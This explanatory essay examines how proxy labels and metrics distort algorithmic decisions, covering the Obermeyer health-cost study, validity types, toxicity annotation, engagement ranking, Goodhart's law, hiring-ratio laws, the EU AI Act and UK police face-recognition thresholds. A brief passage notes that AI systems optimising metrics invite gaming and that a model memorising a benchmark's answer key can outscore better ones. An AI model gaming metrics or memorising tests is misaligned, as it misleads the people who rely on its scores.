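All the metrics that ProPublica and Northpointe applied to COMPAS compare its predictions with a recorded outcome, called a label, so they miss whatever the label leaves out. For COMPAS the label was arrest, which reflects policing as well as crime. Further testing against the same label can't reveal this problem, because the test has the same omissions as the program.

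### Spending as a measure of sickness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that helps American health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the software is meant to find the patients with the greatest needs. It predicted a label that health systems had trusted for years, each patient's cost in the coming year. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans annually.

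The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely see together. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The software looked fair as a predictor of cost. It did not use race, and its scores were roughly calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

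The reason is that the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Overall, Black patients in the study had 58% more active illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. All of these patients had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poorer patients still find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently.

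A simplified model shows why better predictions would not have helped. Suppose that a patient with $H$ illnesses costs $aH$ dollars, where $a$ is larger for people who can get care easily. If a program predicts costs perfectly and selects everyone above $T$ dollars, it selects patients with

$$H > \frac{T}{a}.$$

If $a$ is 20% lower for one group, its members need 25% more illnesses to qualify. The actual gap at the 97th percentile was 26%.

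### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs with the same data and method but different labels. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
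|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each program is the best of the three at predicting its own label. If a hospital ranked them by the costs they captured, the order would be the reverse of a ranking by illnesses. The choice of label also nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

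The study's best-known result is larger and comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the people at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measures the disparity well, but the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, information a program can't have in advance. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a real program could achieve.

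Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking the people with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Predicting costs made some sense, because hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, insurers record bills carefully, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used prediction programs by how well they predicted costs. But total cost is an imprecise label even for a hospital that cares only about money. Care management saves money by preventing emergencies but increases spending on things like primary care, so avoidable costs would be a better label for such a hospital.

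The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Counting illnesses is also flawed because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are. The researchers also compared blood pressure and blood tests, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

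When the label is a proxy, extra information can do harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same case to study how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected. If a developer adds each patient's distance from the nearest clinic, the program may learn, correctly, that people who live far away cost less. Its cost predictions will then improve, but it will pass over more people who are ill and can't easily see a doctor.

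### Reliability and seven kinds of validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social class, and they have developed ways to check whether a measure is any good. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to use these checks before they put a system into service. One of their examples is the scores that many American school districts give teachers. The idea is to work out how much "value" each teacher adds to pupils' test results. One widely used system, EVAAS, assumes roughly that

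$$\text{pupil's score} = \text{district average} + \sum_t w_t\,\tau_t + \text{error},$$

where $\tau_t$ is the effect of teacher $t$ on the pupil and $w_t$ is the share of the pupil's teaching that came from that teacher. The sum includes teachers from earlier years.

A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, received 6 out of 100 from a value-added model one year and 96 the next. Some instability is unavoidable with small classes. If teachers' true effects typically differ by 3 points, and pupils' scores vary by 15 points for other reasons, those other reasons would typically move the average of a class of 25 by $15/\sqrt{25} = 3$ points, so half of the variance in teachers' results would be luck.

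Validity means that the measure captures what people take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds.

| Kind of validity | Question | Teachers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Some do, but a jump from 6 to 96 doesn't |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It counts only test results, and assumes that teachers' effects simply add up |
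| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | Sarah Wysocki got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Scores were lower at schools with more poor or non-white pupils, so they may partly measure who attends |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not in the formula? | High scorers' pupils should also do well in later schooling |
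| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | If teachers improve with practice, scores should tend to rise early in a career |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers lost their jobs, and others taught to the test |

(Jacobs and Wallach discuss the lower scores at some schools as a consequence, and do not themselves give the examples for predictive and hypothesis validity.)

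Unlike the other types of validity, consequential validity concerns a measure's effects, because even an accurate measure can do harm. Jacobs and Wallach include it partly because measures change how people understand what is being measured. If a district sacks teachers with low scores, people may come to think a good teacher is one who raises test results.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that such checks might not have helped with the care programme, because a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure. A check on whether sicker patients cost more would have done so, because across all patients they do. Comparing the software with rival products would not have helped either, since most of them also predicted cost. But Jacobs and Wallach's question about predictive validity is whether people with the same predicted cost are equally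 healthy. Researchers who compared Black and white patients with the same predicted cost found that they clearly were not, so the check works if someone thinks to compare the right groups.

### Are arguments about fairness formulas arguments about fairness?

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in conflicting ways, so they see ProPublica's and Northpointe's formulas as measures of different things.

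If this is right in general, two formulas for the same idea of fairness should lead to the same conclusion, and conflicts should arise only between different ideas. The COMPAS dispute fits this well. Amsterdam's welfare model is harder to classify. The city wanted needless investigations to fall equally on different groups, but the false positive share and the false positive rate led to different conclusions about whether they did. A defender of Jacobs and Wallach could say that these formulas express two ideas, the burden on a group and the risk to an innocent person. But if every difference between formulas counts as a difference in meaning, their claim can't be wrong and explains very little.

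Tests of language models provide a clearer counterexample. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, report that metrics for the same bias sometimes give contradictory results. When two tests of gender stereotyping give conflicting results for a chatbot, the most likely explanation is that at least one of them is a bad test. Some disagreements about fairness are also about facts, such as whether arrest records reflect who commits crimes. Jacobs and Wallach's claim is therefore right about the central COMPAS dispute but doesn't explain every conflict between fairness metrics.

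### When annotators disagree

For some tasks the label is an opinion. To train a program that detects toxic comments, companies pay people, called annotators, to read and judge comments. The developers then usually treat the majority vote as the right answer. This works well for deciding whether a photograph contains a cat, but toxicity is more contentious. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that annotators disagreed in some way on 85% of comments.

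Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed scoring a program by how many people would agree with its decisions. They first had to separate real differences of opinion from slips, so they looked at cases where the same person had judged the same item twice. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability $q$, they will contradict themselves with probability

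$$r = 2q(1-q).$$

Someone who contradicts themselves 18% of the time therefore has a $q$ of 10%. Now suppose that a share $p$ of annotators called a comment toxic. For a yes/no question, the share who would usually call it toxic is

$$p^* = \frac{p - q}{1 - 2q}.$$

If six out of ten annotators called the comment toxic and $q$ is 10%, then $p^*$ is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. A program that removes the comment is right according to the majority vote, but by Gordon and colleagues' method, 37.5% of people would reject its decision.

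On a popular test of toxicity detection, this method reduced the reported AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. Even a program that always matched the majority would get only 0.73, so better engineering can't raise the score unless people agree more. For classic tasks such as recognising objects, the method changed the scores very little.

The two figures measure different things. If a platform has a written rule against threats, annotators can misapply it and a correct decision may be unpopular, so the vote of well-trained annotators may be the better standard. The lower figure better indicates how many users will object, but it doesn't show who they are, and a platform might reasonably give more weight to the people whom a comment insults. The method can also discard sincere minority votes. With $q$ at 10%, for example, it treats a vote of nine to one as unanimous. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk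 by estimating $q$ separately for items with different levels of disagreement.

### Engagement as a measure of what people want

Social media companies can't observe whether a post was worth someone's time, so they predict engagement instead. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Economists would call these revealed preferences, because people show what they want by what they do.

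In one of the largest studies of such a system, Twitter researchers and outside academics randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that the researchers found the usual ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. The experiment did not measure whether users were glad to see what the ranking promoted.

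For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

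The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24) and made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17). Yet participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological feed only for political tweets, by 0.18.

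Twitter's internal tests showed that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets by engagement. But engagement only weakly reflected what users said they wanted overall, and it was misleading for political tweets.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. This tie-break was a value judgement that the researchers added to the users' ratings.

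People's stated preferences are also a proxy. Someone may ask for serious news and be happier with jokes, and participants who rated about 20 tweets may have got tired. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months. But that experiment could not detect whether ranking by engagement encourages people to write angrier posts.

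### Goodhart's law

If anger gets attention, people who want attention have a reason to be angry, and engagement becomes a worse sign of quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The law covers several mechanisms. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. Selection does damage even when everyone is honest, because whoever has the highest score has probably been lucky as well as good. If half of the variation in teachers' scores is luck, we should expect a teacher who scores 6 points above average to be only 3 points better than average. Causal intervention means changing the measure without changing the goal. For example, a video site can increase viewing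 time by starting the next video automatically, without making its videos any better. Adversarial behaviour is deliberate gaming, as when schools manipulate their scores.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, argue that AI makes the problems with metrics worse because most current AI optimises metrics, and does so very efficiently. They expect this to lead to gaming, manipulation and neglect of long-term goals, especially on platforms designed to exploit people's impulses. They recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts. For example, a teacher who sees that a program has raised test results might notice that pupils no longer read for pleasure, which no one had thought to measure. In a talk summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Rachel Thomas similarly said that the number of students taught is not the same as what they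 have understood.

Goodhart's law does not explain every bad proxy. Nobody had gamed the care programme's scores, and spending would have understated Black patients' needs even if no one had made it a target. Keeping a metric secret or changing it often may discourage gaming, but neither would have helped those patients.

### Benchmarks named after abilities

Developers of language models advertise scores on tests of "reasoning", "intelligence" or "bias". In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare such benchmarks with IQ tests. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone intelligent describes what they can do and also praises them. "Healthy" and "open-minded" do the same.

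A test designer has to decide which abilities count, and for a thick concept such as intelligence that means deciding which abilities deserve praise. Some psychologists have tried to avoid this judgement by defining intelligence statistically as $g$, the hidden factor that explains why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. But someone still has to choose the tasks. This definition also leaves open how to define narrower abilities, such as working memory, which are closer to what AI benchmarks test. Checking that scores predict success in life doesn't remove the judgement either, because someone has to define success.

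A score on 500 algebra problems is a fact, and a benchmark called "500 algebra problems" would be hard to fault for hiding a value judgement. Its makers introduce one when they call it a test of reasoning, because the name implies to buyers and researchers that these problems matter more than the ones left out. Such names can last. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) notes that whole research programmes can grow up around a metric, which makes it hard to abandon.

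Bias in generative models is even harder to measure, because a chatbot produces text instead of a yes or no. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose jobs included testing language models for stereotypes and demeaning content. All 12 had rejected at least one public test because it did not suit their needs, and five had been unable to use any. One examined a data set meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using public test data because a model might have seen the answers during training.

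Even when a test works, someone has to interpret the number it produces. One interviewee asked, "when will this number become problematic?" The study shows that people who wanted to use public tests had specific reasons not to. Because the sample was small and few of those invited agreed to take part, it can't show how common these difficulties are.

Truong and colleagues trace many of these failures to a skipped step. Researchers go straight from a broad worry about bias to a formula, without specifying who might be harmed and how. The paper proposes asking three questions: what is the harm or benefit, which differences between people may justify unequal treatment, and which may not? If $b$ is the benefit, $d$ stands for the differences that may justify it and $s$ for those that may not, fairness requires the same distribution of benefits for any two groups $s$ and $s'$ with the same $d$:

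$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d).$$

For a chatbot that writes job references, $b$ could be how favourable the letter is, $d$ the candidate's record and $s$ the candidate's sex. Men and women with equal records should then get equally favourable letters. By contrast, a test that counts how often a model writes "he" after "engineer" doesn't specify who loses what. The formula doesn't settle the ethical question, since people can disagree about whether a career break belongs in $d$ or in $s$, but anyone who uses it has to state which they chose.

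### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Nobody can measure most goals directly, so pointing out that a metric is a proxy is not much of an objection. People who only need to know which of two systems is better can also tolerate a lot of error. Suppose that a system's score is its true quality $G$ plus some error $e$. System A is better than system B and also scores higher if

$$G_A - G_B > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad G_A - G_B > e_B - e_A.$$

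Errors in a benchmark's answer key affect the ranking of models only when they affect some models' scores more than others. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, all models that haven't memorised it lose about the same share of their marks, and the better model will usually still win. But a model that has memorised the key will get marks for reproducing the wrong answers and may beat a better one.

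*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) similarly defends tests of how closely artificial neural networks resemble brains, arguing that Goodhart's law has not spoiled them. Its reasons are that the biggest gains came from real advances in AI, simple tricks did not produce a perfect match, and different metrics broadly agree. The paper also acknowledges that all the metrics might be picking up the same irrelevant features. Agreement between metrics is reassuring only if they are unlikely to share a flaw. For example, ten programs that predict medical costs may agree closely and all underestimate the same patients' needs.

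The defence therefore holds when the error is about the same for everything being ranked, or when the real differences are large enough to outweigh it. Cost meets this condition better among patients with equal access to care than among Black and white patients together. Judged by users' own ratings, engagement put Twitter's two feeds in the right order overall but in the wrong order for political tweets. A proxy that ranks well can still be useless for setting an acceptance level, because a shared error cancels out when scores are compared but remains in each absolute score.

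Developers can check a proxy by measuring the goal more directly in a small sample. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 people, and Gordon and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough to estimate how far disagreement limits a program's score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested the AEquity method on the health spending case and found that it could identify the least biased of the three labels using data from 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. A hospital could run a check of that size before buying software, but it would have to suspect in advance that it should compare patients by race, and it would need records that reflect health more closely than spending does.

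## Legal duties written as numbers, 1978 to 2026

Developers and their customers usually decide which metric to use and what score is good enough, but regulators sometimes decide when the requirement is a legal duty. American agencies adopted a ratio for assessing hiring in 1978, and New York City later based a law on hiring algorithms on the same ratio. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate but specifies no metric or minimum score. In Britain, police chiefs decide how similar two faces must be before a national database reports a match. They raised that threshold in 2024 and reversed the decision a month later.

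### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Suppose that 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants get jobs. The ratio of the two selection rates is

$$\frac{35/100}{50/100} = 0.70.$$

Because this ratio is below four-fifths, federal enforcement agencies would generally regard it as evidence of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice harming one group more than others. The rule always compares a group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group.

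An official needs only four counts to apply the four-fifths rule, which suits agencies with few staff. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, say that regulators use the rule only for employment, and only outside court.

Judges prefer tests of statistical significance, partly because the ratio of selection rates ignores the number of applicants. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women get jobs, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women get jobs, the ratio is an acceptable 0.84, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But with enough applicants, small gaps also become statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 50% and 49% would differ significantly.

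The ratio also depends on whether it compares hires or rejections. If an employer hires 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.92, well above four-fifths, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

### From a rule of thumb to a software setting

The ratio could help with only part of a case in an American court. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then argue that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. The court may also have to decide which population to use for comparison. If few women fight fires in Brooklyn, for example, the relevant population might be that of Brooklyn or of all of New York City.

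In 2015, an influential computer science paper reduced all this to one line, defining "disparate impact" as a ratio of 0.8 or less between two groups' selection rates in a data set. According to Watkins and colleagues, this definition turned a guide for agencies dealing with employers into a test for any decision about any two groups. It also changed the comparison group from the group with the highest rate to the majority. If an employer selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the majority's ratio under the 1978 rule is 0.67, which signals a possible problem. Under the 2015 definition, the ratio is 1.5, so the difference does not count as disparate impact.

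Fairness software then spread the 80% threshold. Watkins and colleagues examined seven tools, and six of them suggested it. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to other metrics, and gave a "pass" to any group whose false positive rate was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. By that standard, COMPAS would fail on false positive rates and pass on precision, so the threshold doesn't settle which of the two metrics matters.

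Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception. It suggested no threshold and warned users about taking a measure out of context. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, when there wasn't one, had taken 80% from a rival tool.

A ratio of 0.5 gives a developer reason to investigate, so the software is useful as an alarm. But a ratio of 0.81 does not prove legality. Some tools include a technique that alters the data until the ratio is high enough, which does not show that the employer's test is relevant to the job.

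### The rule's uncertain status in 2026

In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on law, declared the Guidelines unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability based on outcomes alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. One of its examples is the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city risked a lawsuit whether it kept the results or discarded them.

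The danger is real and is a case of Goodhart's law. In the example with 50 men and 35 women, the employer could reach a ratio of 0.8 by hiring five more women regardless of their test results, while keeping a badly designed test.

But the Guidelines allow a low ratio if the employer validates the test, which means gathering evidence that it relates to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this requirement too strict, and would instead presume that tests are job-related and hold employers liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices". The main dispute is therefore about how much evidence an employer should need to justify unequal results, and changing the 0.8 threshold would not resolve it.

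The Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the federal personnel office dropped them from its hiring rules on 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against private employers, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. It also reported that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines.

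If the Guidelines disappear, employers will lose a familiar warning sign, but disparate impact will remain illegal because Congress wrote the prohibition into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), written by lawyers in Daily Report, therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their results.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It applies to employers who use software to replace or substantially assist decisions about hiring and promotion. They must commission an independent audit each year and publish an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

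$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

Many programs score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces each group's selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, it will interview 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

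The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.25 still complies. It doesn't require ratios for age or disability. Auditors don't have to check whether the scores predict job performance, and a program that ranked applicants at random would probably have impact ratios close to 1.

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers judge for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies.

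### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, sets no numerical threshold. It requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lives. High-risk systems include many of those used in education, policing and public services, and some regulated products such as medical devices.

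"Accuracy" here means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, not the share of its predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point to this definition in the European Commission's instructions to standards bodies. A company therefore could not defend a melanoma detector that flags nobody by saying that 99.8% of its predictions are correct.

The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, still largely makes the four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find in any such evaluation.

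| Choice | What the Act requires | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting metrics | List the metrics and justify them | How much worse one error is than another |
| Balancing metrics | Report accuracy for relevant groups of people | Whether to merge misses and false alarms into one score |
| Measuring them | Use test data suited to the system's purpose | Which characteristics the data must match, and how to estimate the margin of error |
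| Setting an acceptance level | Reach a level appropriate to the purpose, the risks and the state of the art | The number |

The Act requires separate results for groups of people but not for kinds of error, so a provider could hide a serious problem. Suppose a cancer detector is tested on two groups, each with 100 cancer patients. It finds 80 cancers and raises 40 false alarms in the first group, and finds 60 and raises 5 in the second. Its F1 score is 0.73 in both, so a report giving only F1 for each group would show no difference, although the detector misses twice as many cancers in the second group.

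Test data can have a similar gap. Developers often match the proportions of women and of dark-skinned patients in the population, but the test set can still contain hardly any dark-skinned women. Matching every combination of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis takes a very large data set, so developers have to decide which combinations matter most.

A provider that sets an acceptance level by comparing its system with doctors must still choose between the average doctor and the best one. The level also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software replacing a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to.

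The provider also has to decide how to account for chance in test results. If a detector finds 190 of 200 melanomas, its recall is 95%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or a range of 92% to 98%. With an acceptance level of 93%, the detector passes if only the estimate has to reach that level, but fails if the whole range does.

European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-2, to help companies comply. Once the EU formally adopts it, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duties. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document, but not how to weigh errors or what score is enough. Standards bodies tend to avoid ethical questions, and experts in many fields don't agree on acceptable error rates. In most cases providers assess their own compliance,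 so the company that profits from a system is the first to decide whether it is accurate enough to sell.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set its duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

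### Face recognition and the British police

A police officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, can search about 19 million photographs of people whom police have previously detained. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. A false match can harm the person in the database, whom the police may now investigate, but not the unknown suspect.

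The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test facial recognition software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police photographs. In some searches the database also contained a picture of the volunteer, so the software had a true match to find, while in the rest any result was a false match.

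| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 0.4% for Black men and zero for white men. False matches were concentrated among Black women and, to a lesser extent, Asian men and women.

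The effect of raising the threshold also depends on the group. Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 14 true matches in every 1,000 searches for Black women who are in the database, and prevent 87 false matches in every 1,000 searches for Black women who are not. For white women, it would lose 18 true matches and prevent only one false match. Someone who thinks a lost match is three times as bad as a false one would want the higher threshold for Black women and the lower one for white women. Police use one threshold for everybody, so they have to decide which group's errors matter more.

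A single comparison between groups also cannot show which threshold is fairest. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it was about five times as high, but the difference between the two rates had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. The lower threshold looks fairer when judged by the ratio, although it would expose far more Black women to suspicion.

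At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of true matches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A missed match may spare a guilty person, but it also fails the victim, and police sometimes use the system to identify people who are missing or dead.

### Who moved the threshold

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the technology's bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for potential matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

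At about 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match fell from 14,000 to 3,500. If most of the leads had been correct, the laboratory's results would suggest a much smaller fall, because the software still found 92% of true matches at a threshold of 0.90. Either many of the lost leads were false, or blurred pictures from real investigations score much lower than the laboratory's clear photographs. The laboratory warned that a threshold may need adjusting for image quality. The police could have settled this by checking how many of the lost leads had identified the right person, but the reported figures count only potential matches.

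The Home Office minister Sarah Jones explained in *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces. The aim is to balance fairness between groups against finding true matches, and the Home Office issues no guidance on where that balance lies. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. However, the Home Office's summary says the system finds over 99% of true matches at the setting police use, which points to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table.

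Outsiders had little chance to object. Jones said in another answer that the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which calls the delay disappointing.

Officials defend the searches by saying that people make the decisions. A trained operator and an investigator both check every potential match, and they must find other evidence before acting. These checks should remove many false matches, but the laboratory did not test how many. By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake.

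A year later, police inspectors found that the safeguard was weaker than the Home Office had suggested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, says that some investigators didn't know they had to look for other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.

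Who comes under suspicion also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.70 if searches had the same demographic mix as recent arrests. Black women would account for about 1% of searches but 9% of the top-ranked false matches, while white men would account for 69% of searches and 29% of those false matches. White men would still be the largest group wrongly matched, because police would search for them much more often. A fairer algorithm would correct the gap between Black women's share of searches and their share of false matches, but not any bias in whom police search for.

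### Live cameras

Police also use live face recognition, which scans passers-by and alerts officers when someone resembles a person on a watchlist. Individual forces have chosen their own thresholds for these alerts. PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition* reports that Essex and Suffolk used 0.55, and that Suffolk would consider going lower in exceptional cases, such as a search for suspects after a terrorist attack. This follows the threshold rule, since missing a terrorist is worse than missing a thief, but a lower threshold would also lead officers to stop more people by mistake. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex later paused its live system over possible problems with accuracy and bias.

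False alerts are rare at higher thresholds. The parliamentary research office POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct at a threshold of 0.6, a precision of 99.5%. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes an earlier official test of the London system, which found no significant difference between ethnic groups at 0.60 or above, but more false matches for Black people at 0.58 and 0.56.

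The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about another product. With 18,000 people on the watchlist and a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers it was looking for and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 5,700. The laboratory considered the software equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50.

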